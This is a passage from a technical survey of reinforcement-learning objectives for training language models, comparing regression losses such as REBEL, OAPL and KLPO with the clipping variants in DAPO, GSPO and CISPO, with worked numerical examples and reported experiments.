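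REBEL (short for "regression to relative reward-based RL", 2024) removes the normaliser by subtracting one response's equation from another's. The normaliser cancels because it is the same for every response to a prompt.

A*-PO (2025) and OAPL (2026) estimate the normaliser from a group of $G$ sampled responses:

$$\hat c=\beta\log\Big(\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}e^{R_j/\beta}\Big).$$

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K1.5 and K2 with a form of *policy mirror descent* whose loss replaces $\hat c$ with the group's mean reward. The two are close when $\beta$ is large.

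KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO), which Zhang proposed in 2026, fits the normaliser as the intercept of the regression. For a given trainer policy, the intercept that minimises the average of $(\beta\ell-R+c)^2$ is the average of $R-\beta\ell$. Under the sampler, the average of $-\ell$ is a KL divergence, so

$$c_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[R(y)]+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

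When the trainer reaches $\pi^*$, this equals the exact normaliser. The formula also shows what Kimi's mean reward leaves out, namely the KL term.

| Method | Treatment of the normaliser | Responses per prompt | Policy in the log-ratio's denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | cancels between two responses | 2 | latest policy before the update |
| Kimi's loss | mean reward | a group | latest policy before the update |
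| A*-PO | estimate $\hat c$ | a group | fixed reference |
| OAPL | estimate $\hat c$ | a group | sampler |
| KLPO, token version | fitted intercept | 1 | sampler |

### REBEL's loss with numbers

In the RLHF version that Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, restate, each round draws two responses per prompt from the latest policy and scores both, for example with a learned reward model. It then minimises

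$$\Big(\beta\big[\ell(y_1)-\ell(y_2)\big]-\big[R(y_1)-R(y_2)\big]\Big)^2.$$

Suppose the rewards are 1.2 and 0.4, and $\beta=0.5$. The rewards differ by 0.8, so the loss is zero when the two log-ratios differ by $0.8/0.5=1.6$. The table follows one pair through training.

| $\ell$, better response | $\ell$, worse response | Loss | Gradient weight, better | Gradient weight, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
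| 0 | 0 | 0.64 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.36 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1.0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.04 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| −2.0 | −3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row has the same weights as RLOO with two responses. As the gap widens, the weights shrink, and they change sign once it passes 1.6. The last row shows a weakness of comparing pairs. The loss is zero even though the better response has lost 86% of its original probability, because the worse response has lost even more. A loss over every pair of possible responses would prevent this, since probabilities sum to one and cannot all fall together, but two responses per prompt provide much less protection.

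*Contrastive Policy Gradient* (2024) uses the same pairwise loss, which is similar to the one Cohere used for Command A. Sahu and Wells contribute variants of REBEL for cases where users' preferences differ from those in the training data. They report that these variants outperform earlier robust methods on preference-alignment tasks, but the tests vary the preferences, not the age of the data.

### The regression gradient without the importance weight

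Write $d(y)=R(y)-c(x)-\beta\,\ell(y)$ for the part of the reward that the log-ratio does not yet account for. Up to a constant factor, a descent step on the squared loss moves the parameters along

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[d(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The more direct approach is to maximise the regularised return, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\mu)$. Its gradient is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[(R-\beta\ell)\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$. Subtracting $c(x)$ as a baseline changes nothing, because this average is over the trainer's own responses. Importance sampling then turns it into an average over the sampler's responses:

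$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[r(y)\,d(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad r(y)=e^{\ell(y)}.$$

As Zhang points out, the two gradients differ only by the factor $r(y)$. For the six standard cases, with $\beta=1$ and $A=R-c$, the weights are:

| | $r=0.5$ | $r=1$ | $r=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A=+1$, regression | +1.69 | +1 | +0.59 |
| $A=+1$, regularised return | +0.85 | +1 | +0.89 |
| $A=-1$, regression | −0.31 | −1 | −1.41 |
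| $A=-1$, regularised return | −0.15 | −1 | −2.11 |

The regression weights are the same as APA's, except that the ratio is now taken against the sampler. The two gradients differ modestly at these ratios but far more for long responses. In the earlier example, the ratios of 1,000 tokens multiply to about 21,000, and an importance-weighted update would have to clip or cap that product. The log-ratio is only 9.95, so with $\beta=0.01$ the regression weight falls by about 0.1.

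Dropping $r$ has a drawback when the model cannot match the target exactly. The regularised return minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which averages errors over the responses that the trainer now produces. The regression minimises the average of $\log^2(\pi_\theta/\pi^*)$ over the sampler's responses, so it gives little weight to an error on a response that has only recently become common. Zhang proves that, given the exact normaliser and a flexible enough model, any data that cover every possible response lead to the same target, but no finite batch of text comes close to that coverage.

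### REINFORCE as one regression step

In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from the pairwise loss and arrive at REINFORCE. For $K$ responses to one prompt, let $a_i=R_i-\beta\,\ell(y_i)$, with the trainer's current parameters as the reference point for $\ell$, and sum $(a_i-a_j)^2$ over all pairs. Before the first gradient step every log-ratio is zero, so each pair's gradient is

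$$-2\beta\,(R_i-R_j)\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\big).$$

Collecting the terms for response $i$ gives $\sum_j(R_i-R_j)=K(R_i-\bar R)$, where $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward. The whole sum is therefore

$$-2\beta K\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

A descent step on the pairwise loss is thus a REINFORCE step with the group mean as baseline. The derivation never uses the distribution that the responses came from, and Yao and colleagues call REINFORCE an off-policy method in this sense. REINFORCE takes one step towards the exponential target, and the new parameters then become the reference point for the next step.

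This interpretation doesn't guarantee that REINFORCE works on arbitrary data, and Yao and colleagues give a counterexample. Three actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and a fixed sampler chooses them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The mean reward is 0.58, so on average each update changes the three logits in proportion to −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042. The second-best action gains fastest because the sampler chooses it more often, and the policy converges on it. By contrast, the exponential target at $\beta=0.05$ gives the best action a probability of 90%. A method that completes the regression before moving the reference point can therefore recover from the sampler's bias, but one that only repeats the first step on the same data cannot.

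### Clipping against importance weights

To separate the effects of the ratio and the mask in GRPO's loss, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, with an answer checker as the reward and data of varying staleness. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a variant that kept the mask but removed the ratio from the gradient weight performed almost the same as GRPO, whereas REINFORCE without a mask collapsed. Results were similar for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on ToolACE, a tool-calling dataset which also has reference answers.

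Removing the ratio could hardly have had a large effect at this clip range, because the ratio changes the weight of most unmasked tokens by at most a fifth. The collapse without a mask is stronger evidence, and it agrees with the other failures of REINFORCE on stale data. The clip hardly mattered in *Back to Basics*, but those runs took only two steps per batch, so the two results are compatible.

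Yao and colleagues also widened the clip range to leave ratios from 0.4 to 3 unmasked, still without the importance weight. This sped up learning without loss of stability, except when all the data came from the initial model. On GSM8K, dropping some low-reward responses or giving extra weight to high-reward ones worked about as well as the wide clip. Stale data evidently require some limit on the update, but these results suggest it needn't involve an importance weight. The squared penalty in the regression losses is another way to limit the update.

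### How a baseline changes the target

Kimi's loss and OAPL both fit $\beta\ell(y)$ to an advantage $A(y)$, and they differ only in what they subtract from the reward. Expanding the square, as with APA, shows that both maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[A(y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{2}\ell(y)^2\Big].$$

As with REINFORCE, a baseline on stale data changes the policy at which training settles. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, work out that policy. Let $\rho(y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ be its ratio to the sampler. Maximising the objective subject to probabilities summing to one gives

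$$\log\rho(y)+\tau\rho(y)=\frac{A(y)}{\beta},$$

where $\tau$ is the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint. For $\tau>0$ the solution is

$$\rho(y)=\frac1\tau\,W\big(\tau e^{A(y)/\beta}\big),$$

where $W$, the *Lambert W function*, returns the number $w$ for which $we^w$ equals its argument.

In the first equation, $A/\beta$ is the regression target for each response's log-ratio. If the probabilities implied by these targets sum to more than one, the policy cannot match every target. Each log-ratio then falls short by $\tau\rho$, so the shortfall is largest for the responses whose probability has grown most. If the implied probabilities sum to less than one, the policy has probability left over, so $\tau$ is negative and the log-ratios overshoot their targets. The overshoot is also largest for the responses whose probability has grown most.

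The earlier example of two equally likely tokens with rewards of 1 and 0 shows the size of the effect if we treat each token as a whole response and set $\beta=0.5$. If we train on the sampler's data until the loss reaches its minimum, the result depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Advantages | $\tau$ | Final probability of the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean minus $\beta$) | +1, 0 | 1.12 | 0.73 |
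| 0.5 (mean) | +0.5, −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| 0.72 (exact normaliser) | +0.28, −0.72 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0, −1 | −0.33 | 0.93 |

Sakhi and colleagues distinguish three regimes by the sign of $\tau$:

- With $\tau>0$, the target is more cautious than the exponential one. At $\tau=1$, a response with $A/\beta=10$ gets a ratio of about 8, compared with 22,000 under the exponential target. They call this *pessimism*, because the policy doesn't stake everything on a few high rewards in old data.
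- With $\tau=0$, the target is exactly exponential. A small error in the baseline moves it into one of the other regimes.
- With $\tau<0$, the target is more aggressive than the exponential one. The sensitivity of $\rho$ to $A/\beta$ is $\rho/(1+\tau\rho)$, and as the denominator approaches zero, small errors in the advantage produce large changes in the policy.

REBEL avoids this dependence because it uses the difference between two responses' rewards, so a baseline cancels. In the example, its loss on the same data is smallest at 0.88, whatever constant is added to the rewards.

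### Why OAPL uses two temperatures

OAPL's estimate $\hat c$ is designed to produce the exponential target, and it makes the average of $e^{A/\beta}$ exactly 1 within each sampled group. But the estimate varies from group to group, so the same response would receive different advantages in different groups, and the loss effectively fits their average. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so for these averaged advantages the mean of $e^{A/\beta}$ over all responses falls below 1 and $\tau$ becomes negative. Sakhi and colleagues conclude that OAPL's theoretical advantage puts it in the unstable regime for any finite group size.

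This argument imagines each response appearing in many different groups, while in practice a long response appears once. It therefore applies to a language model only to the extent that the model generalises across similar responses. The advantages within a single group point to a more immediate problem. For one correct response and three incorrect ones, with rewards of 1 and 0, they are:

| Temperature in $\hat c$ | $\hat c$ | Advantage, correct | Advantage, each incorrect |
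|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | +0.74 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 0.36 | +0.64 | −0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | +0.14 | −0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | +0.01 | −0.99 |

At a low temperature, the first update hardly raises the probability of the correct response and mostly lowers the probabilities of the incorrect ones. Strong negative updates on stale data also destabilised plain REINFORCE.

In practice, OAPL uses one temperature for the penalty on the log-ratio and a much larger one for $\hat c$. This is the case at the top of the table, where the advantages are close to reward minus group mean (+0.75 and −0.25). Sakhi and colleagues show that as the second temperature becomes very large, $\tau$ is positive unless all rewards are equal. In this limit, OAPL is the same as Kimi's loss. They note that A*-PO and OAPL have given good results in large-scale reasoning, and their analysis suggests that these results are partly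 due to the departure from the exponential target.

### Shifting the advantage by beta

Sakhi and colleagues propose the advantage $R-\bar R+\beta$, the first row in the table of baselines, to guarantee the cautious regime without a second temperature. Its average under the sampler is $\beta$, and they prove that this makes $\tau$ at least 1. As with REINFORCE on stale data, lowering the baseline by $\beta$ adds a penalty of $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Yao and colleagues describe the same effect in Meta's *Asymmetric REINFORCE*, where lowering the baseline makes the policy partly imitate the sampler.

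Sakhi and colleagues compared this method with OAPL by training Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems with checkable answers. They used groups of four responses, each up to 4,096 tokens long. They measured the model's accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and the entropy of its outputs.

With data 32 updates old, the shifted-advantage method remained stable at $\beta$ = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. OAPL became unstable at the smaller values, and its entropy and reward both fell sharply. At lags of 128 and 256 updates, the shifted-advantage method reached higher reward than OAPL and its entropy stayed steady, while OAPL's entropy either collapsed or grew erratically, depending on the lag.

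This is good evidence that a regression loss can learn from data hundreds of updates old, but weaker evidence that the shift helps. The version of OAPL in these tests used a single temperature, so it lacked the modification that OAPL relies on in practice. At $\beta=0.001$, the shift adds only 0.001 to advantages with magnitudes of about 0.25 to 0.75, so the proposed method is nearly identical to Kimi's loss. A run with the plain group mean would have shown whether the shift contributes anything beyond the change of baseline.

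### KLPO's fitted intercept at each token

KLPO avoids estimating the baseline from several responses by applying the regression to each token choice. Its response-level version still needs several responses per prompt, because with only one, the estimate $\hat c$ equals that response's own reward and nothing is left to fit. At the token level, the quantity to fit is the sampler's advantage, which averages zero at every prefix, so the intercept reduces to $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\mu(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t))$. The trainer can compute this from two next-token distributions.

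The advantage would normally require a critic. KLPO uses the response's final reward instead, which for a given token and prefix equals the advantage on average, plus a baseline that depends only on the prefix. To make that baseline cancel on stale data, KLPO subtracts from each token's gradient its average over the sampler's next-token distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_t\big(R-\beta\log r_t\big)\Big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)-\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mu}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\Big)\Big].$$

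The expression in the last pair of brackets averages zero under the sampler, so adding a constant to the reward does not change the expected gradient, just as with fresh data. *Score centring* (2026) applies the same correction but multiplies it by the reward alone. The term $-\beta\log r_t$ makes KLPO a regression, because it weakens the update as the trainer nears the target.

Bellman Policy Optimization (BPO, 2026) uses the same token targets but squares the sum of the errors along a response. Each error has mean zero given the prefix, so the cross terms vanish and the expected square of the sum equals the expected sum of squares. BPO's exact loss therefore matches KLPO's, but its practical loss uses approximations and reintroduces clipping.

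Centring requires the sampler's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, and Zhang considers three ways to reduce the memory this takes. The system can draw a few extra tokens from the sampler at each prefix, which keeps the gradient correct on average but adds noise. It can store only the most probable tokens and merge the rest into one category. It can also store just the sampled token's probability and treat all other tokens as a single alternative, as BPO does. With either kind of merging, the centred gradient no longer averages exactly zero, so a constant added to the reward can affect training again. This matters for learned reward models, whose zero point is arbitrary.

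Zhang supports KLPO with proofs and leaves large-scale tests to future work. The proofs assume complete responses from a known sampler, with none discarded because of their outcome, which rules out the common practice of filtering out some incorrect answers. They also require a loss that sums over tokens, because dividing by the length of each response breaks the cancellation. If a batch mixes data from several samplers, each sampler has its own target, and training produces a compromise between them.

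### A moving or a fixed reference

REBEL, Kimi's loss and OAPL move their reference as training proceeds, whereas APA and A*-PO keep it fixed. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches by *coverage*, which measures how many samples a policy needs on average to produce an optimal response. The paper constructs a problem where the starting model needs at most six samples on average, but the number of steps REINFORCE takes grows exponentially as the required accuracy increases. Even with exact gradients, the probability of the best response at first falls almost to zero, and the gradient that could restore it vanishes too, although expected reward rises throughout.

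A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy end up near the optimum also lets the best response become very rare along the way. Moving the reference each round removes this conflict, because a strong penalty can keep each round's change small while the changes add up. If every round reached its exponential target exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{start}}\,e^{tR/\beta}$, and its expected reward would be within $\beta\log C/t$ of the best possible, where $C$ is the starting model's coverage. With $C=6$ and $\beta=1$, getting within 0.01 would take at most 180 rounds.

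Huang and colleagues prove that each round need only be solved approximately, and they bound the number of samples that particular losses need to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. The bound is on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for a version of REBEL that samples both responses from the latest policy, and $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ for Kimi's loss. The mean baseline in Kimi's loss pulls the policy back towards the sampler, as in the example where the policy stopped at 0.83, and keeping this bias small takes a larger $\beta$ and more rounds. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't show that REBEL is faster in practice.

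The theory also depends on solving each round reasonably well. If the reference moves after every gradient step, all log-ratios return to zero and the method reduces to REINFORCE, as Yao and colleagues' derivation shows. In Huang and colleagues' simulation of a problem like the constructed one, the reference moved every 100 steps, far more than the usual one to four. Their full guarantees apply to a simplified model in which the reward and the log-probabilities, up to normalisation, are linear functions of fixed features. Huang and colleagues haven't yet tested the predictions on language models.

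The theory treats the reward as the true goal. Moving the reference removes the limit on total drift, so it is easier to justify when the reward comes from a reliable answer checker. With a learned reward, as in RLHF, a trainer could keep a separate penalty in the reward for drifting from the starting model.

### The cost of long responses and pairs

A response's log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so errors in it accumulate with length. Suppose the generation and training software compute log-probabilities that differ randomly for each token, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 10,000 tokens, independent errors add up to a standard deviation of 2. A consistent error of 0.001 per token would add up to 10. With $\beta=1$, either error would be larger than a reward of 0 or 1, while with $\beta=0.01$ they would change the gradient weight by 0.02 and 0.1. A small $\beta$ is therefore better for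 long responses, but single-temperature OAPL was least stable when $\beta$ was small. The version of KLPO above multiplies each token's gradient by a coefficient that contains only that token's log-ratio, so these errors don't accumulate in the coefficient.

REBEL has another problem when it pairs a short response with a long one. The difference between their log-ratios then depends mainly on the long response's log-ratio, including any numerical error in it.

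Pairs and groups also complicate asynchronous training, because the system has to wait for every response to a prompt before it can use any of them. Once all the responses are in, Kimi's loss and OAPL need only a stored advantage for each one, so the trainer can put members of a group in different minibatches. But REBEL's gradient depends on the current log-probabilities of both responses in a pair, so the trainer has to process them together at every step.

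## Changes to the ratio or its clip in DAPO, GSPO and CISPO

Most systems that train language models to reason still use PPO's probability ratio, with changes to either the ratio or the clip. The usual starting point is GRPO, which combines PPO's clip with group advantages. DAPO raises the clip's upper limit, GSPO replaces the token ratios with one ratio per response, and CISPO caps the ratio without masking any token. Nearly all the experiments below used an answer checker as the reward.

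### GRPO's objective

Leaving out the KL penalty, GRPO's objective in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for $G$ responses to one prompt is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)\right].$$

All tokens in response $i$ share the advantage $A_i$, so their gradient weights can differ only if their ratios differ. These weights are the same as PPO's, including where they are zero, except that GRPO also divides each one by the length of its response.

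Dividing each response's loss by its length gives every response equal influence, so a token in a 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response with the same advantage. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, argues that this makes the model learn too little from good long answers and penalises gibberish and repetition in long answers too lightly. DAPO therefore divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight whatever the length of its response.

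### Clip-Higher in DAPO

In the first GRPO runs for DAPO, the policy's entropy fell quickly (*entropy collapse*), and for some questions the sampled responses became nearly identical. If all the responses to a question get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

*DAPO* attributes part of the problem to the upper end of the clip. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a good token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip masks it, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which is above 1, so the clip never masks it. Common tokens can therefore keep gaining probability, while rare ones soon stop receiving a gradient. In DAPO's training runs, the tokens masked at the upper end had a mean probability below 0.2.

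*Clip-Higher* sets the two ends of the interval separately, with $\epsilon_{\text{low}}=0.2$ and $\epsilon_{\text{high}}=0.28$. This changes the gradient weight from zero to $rA$, but only for good tokens with ratios between 1.2 and 1.28. The weights in the six standard cases stay the same, because a good token at $r=1.5$ is still outside the interval.

For a single batch the extra room is tiny, since the token at 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012. But the ratio resets with every batch, so the difference compounds. If a token rose exactly to its limit each time, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 22 batches with the old limit and 16 with the new one. (The clip doesn't strictly enforce this limit, because masked tokens can keep moving.)

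DAPO leaves the lower end at 0.2 because a wider range there would let training push bad tokens towards zero probability and shrink the set of responses that the model samples. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) links the lower clip to higher entropy and the upper clip to lower entropy. This fits DAPO's reasoning, since the upper clip limits how much probability rare good tokens gain, and the lower clip limits how much bad tokens lose as they become rare.

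Entropy stayed higher with Clip-Higher, and responses were more diverse. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found that Clip-Higher helped retain entropy in long training runs on reasoning tasks. Its effect on accuracy is harder to judge. The DAPO team trained Qwen2.5-32B with a checker that gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. They added their changes one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, averaging over 32 attempts per problem.

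| Change, added to all those above it | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 30 |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Clip-Higher | 38 |
| Gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41 |
| Average the loss over tokens | 42 |
| Replace questions whose responses are all right or all wrong | 50 |

Clip-Higher added two points, or about 0.6 of a problem. A gain that small could easily be noise between training runs, and how much each change appears to help may depend on the order in which the changes were added. Most of DAPO's improvement over GRPO came from how it handles overlong responses and uninformative questions. DAPO takes 16 gradient steps on each batch, far more than in the RLHF experiments where the clip hardly mattered, so the clip had more opportunity to take effect.

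*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) criticises methods of this kind for adjusting the clip without a systematic account of how its thresholds control entropy. Meta's experiments (below) suggest that higher entropy may not be a good target.

### One ratio per response in GSPO

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) keeps the clip but applies it to a ratio for the whole response. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, developed it on Alibaba's Qwen team after GRPO runs on large models had collapsed and could not be recovered from earlier checkpoints. They define

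$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\mu(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\log r_{i,t}\right),$$

the geometric mean of the response's token ratios. The objective averages $\min\big(s_iA_i,\operatorname{clip}(s_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)$ over the group, so the clip masks either a whole response or none of it.

Where the clip is inactive, the chain rule gives the gradient

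$$\nabla(s_iA_i)=s_iA_i\,\nabla\log s_i=\frac{s_iA_i}{|y_i|}\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the prefix, as before. GRPO's gradient has the same form except that $r_{i,t}$, which varies from token to token, takes the place of $s_i$. Suppose a response has four tokens with ratios 0.5, 1, 1 and 2. Their product is 1, so $s_i=1$. Leaving out the common factor of 1/4, and with $\epsilon=0.2$ for GRPO, the weights are:

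| | $r=0.5$ | $r=1$ | $r=1$ | $r=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A=+1$, GRPO | +0.5 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| $A=+1$, GSPO | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| $A=-1$, GRPO | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| $A=-1$, GSPO | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In GSPO, the large changes in the first and last tokens have no effect because they cancel in the average. Its weights here are the same as REINFORCE's.

Zheng and colleagues justify the change by arguing that importance sampling needs many samples from each distribution, whereas GRPO has only one token from each next-token distribution. They argue that the ratios therefore add noise that builds up over long responses. This is only partly convincing, because a token's ratio gives the right correction on average even from one sample, and the gradient averages over every token in the batch. Also, the correct importance weight for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, but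 GSPO uses a root of that product, which importance sampling doesn't justify. It makes more sense to see $s_i$ as a measure of how far the response's probability has moved per token.

#### How much the ratios vary

Suppose that the log-ratios in a 1,000-token response are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.02 and a mean of −0.0002. The mean has to be slightly negative for the ratios to average 1 under the sampler. The typical range below is one standard deviation either side of the mean log-ratio.

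| Quantity | Typical range |
|---|---|
| Ratio of one token | 0.980 to 1.020 |
| Product of all 1,000 ratios | 0.44 to 1.54 |
| GSPO's $s_i$ | 0.9992 to 1.0004 |

Averaging makes $s_i$ far less variable than the ratio of one token, so GSPO needs a much narrower clip range. Zheng and colleagues let $s_i$ fall 0.0003 below 1 or rise 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for the token ratio in GRPO. In the example, GRPO's limits are more than ten standard deviations of the token ratio away from 1 and mask almost nothing. GSPO's limits mask about 17% of good responses and 44% of bad ones, even if the changes in probability are unrelated to the advantages.

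GSPO masked about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO and still learned more efficiently, a result that Zheng and colleagues call counter-intuitive. The share is probably so large because GSPO's clip range is narrow relative to the normal variation in $s_i$ and because GSPO discards every token in a masked response. Zheng and colleagues take the result as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy, but the clip fraction would be high even if those gradients were good.

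Yao and colleagues tested which part of GSPO matters by removing $s_i$ from the gradient weight and keeping the mask. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems scored by a checker, and the learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped. With limits this narrow, $s_i$ is so close to 1 that removing it could hardly change anything. GSPO is in effect REINFORCE with a group baseline, plus a mask for responses whose probability has changed too much.

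#### Mixture-of-experts models

GSPO's main claimed advantage is stable training on *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A small parameter update can change which experts process a token, and the token's probability may then change sharply. In the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Zheng and colleagues found that about 10% of the experts active for the same response changed after each gradient update.

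GRPO did not converge properly on this model without *Routing Replay*, a technique that records which experts the sampler used and makes the trainer reuse them when it computes the ratios. Routing Replay takes extra memory and communication, and GSPO trained stably without it. With four gradient steps per batch and a verifier as the reward, GSPO reached higher training reward than GRPO with Routing Replay for the same compute, and did better on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks.

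Zheng and colleagues explain that the probability of a whole response changes little even when individual token probabilities fluctuate. But going from GRPO to GSPO shrinks the clip range by a larger factor than it shrinks the noise. In the worked example, the noise in a token ratio is a tenth of GRPO's clip range, while the noise in $s_i$ is larger than GSPO's clip range. A better explanation may be that GSPO has no large gradient weights. If a token with a negative advantage has its ratio jump to 50 after a change of experts, GRPO gives it a weight of $50A$, while GSPO gives it about the same weight as every other token in the response.

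The same averaging makes GSPO less sensitive to random differences between the generation and training software. Zheng and colleagues suggest that trainers could therefore use the generation software's probabilities without recomputing them.

*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that a shared ratio obscures which tokens deserve credit, and *HISPO* (2026) criticises GSPO for treating a whole chain of reasoning as a single unit. But GRPO doesn't identify the useful tokens either, because it gives every token in a response the same advantage. Its ratios measure how much each token's probability has changed since sampling, not how much the token helped. Zheng and colleagues provide a variant, GSPO-token, that keeps the response-level ratio and mask but lets the advantage vary between tokens, as it can in conversations with several turns.

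### Capped weights in CISPO

Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO, where IS stands for importance sampling) comes from the Chinese company MiniMax. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that its base model rarely produced words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of direction in the model's reasoning. In early GRPO runs, the ratios of these tokens rose sharply after the first update, so the clip masked them for the rest of the batch. With 16 rounds of updates per batch, this removed most of their signal. Raising the clip's upper limit, as DAPO does, helped less than the team wanted.

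CISPO moves the clip from the objective to the weight. Without a lower limit, which is how MiniMax ran it, the objective is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{CISPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_i\sum_t\operatorname{sg}\big(\min(r_{i,t},c)\big)\,A_i\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\right].$$

Here $c$ is the cap, and $\operatorname{sg}$ (*stop-gradient*) tells the software to treat its argument as a constant when differentiating. Only $\log\pi_\theta$ has a gradient, so each token's weight is $\min(r,c)A$. Unlike PPO's clipped term, which is constant, CISPO's factor of $\log\pi_\theta$ keeps its gradient after the ratio reaches the cap. With $c=1.2$, the six cases are:

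| | $r=0.5$ | $r=1$ | $r=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A=+1$, CISPO | +0.5 | +1 | +1.2 |
| $A=+1$, PPO | +0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| $A=-1$, CISPO | −0.5 | −1 | −1.2 |
| $A=-1$, PPO | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |

Below the cap, CISPO has the same gradient as the unclipped surrogate $rA$. Above the cap, its gradient is $cA\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which is the gradient of $cA\,(1+\log(r/c))$, with the constant chosen so that the two pieces meet at $r=c$. For a token with $r=10$, $A=1$ and $c=1.2$, the unclipped surrogate is 10, PPO's is 1.2 and CISPO's is 3.7. CISPO's surrogate still increases with $r$ above the cap, but more slowly as $r$ grows.

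CISPO therefore has no trust region. The update keeps pushing up a good token's ratio at the capped strength, however far the ratio has already risen. For bad tokens, the cap bounds the weights that PPO leaves unbounded, and with no lower limit, the weight shrinks as the token becomes rarer, so the push fades. Statisticians call this capping *truncated importance sampling*. Lambert describes it as accepting more bias to reduce variance, because the capped weight no longer fully corrects for the difference between sampler and trainer, but no single token can dominate the gradient.

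MiniMax compared CISPO with GRPO and DAPO by training Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's mathematics problems, with a checker grading the answers. After the same number of steps, CISPO was more accurate than both on AIME 2024, and it matched DAPO's accuracy in half as many steps. These results come from CISPO's own developers and cover one model and one benchmark of 30 problems.

### Meta's ScaleRL study

The largest comparison of DAPO, GSPO and CISPO comes from a group that invented none of them. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly at Meta, to study how the results of reinforcement learning depend on compute. They fitted a curve to the share of held-out problems that the model solved after compute $C$:

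$$R_C=R_0+\frac{R_\infty-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting score and $R_\infty$ the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the score rises. The formula separates methods that learn faster from methods that reach a higher ceiling. Three repeats of the same run suggested an error margin of about 0.02 on the ceiling.

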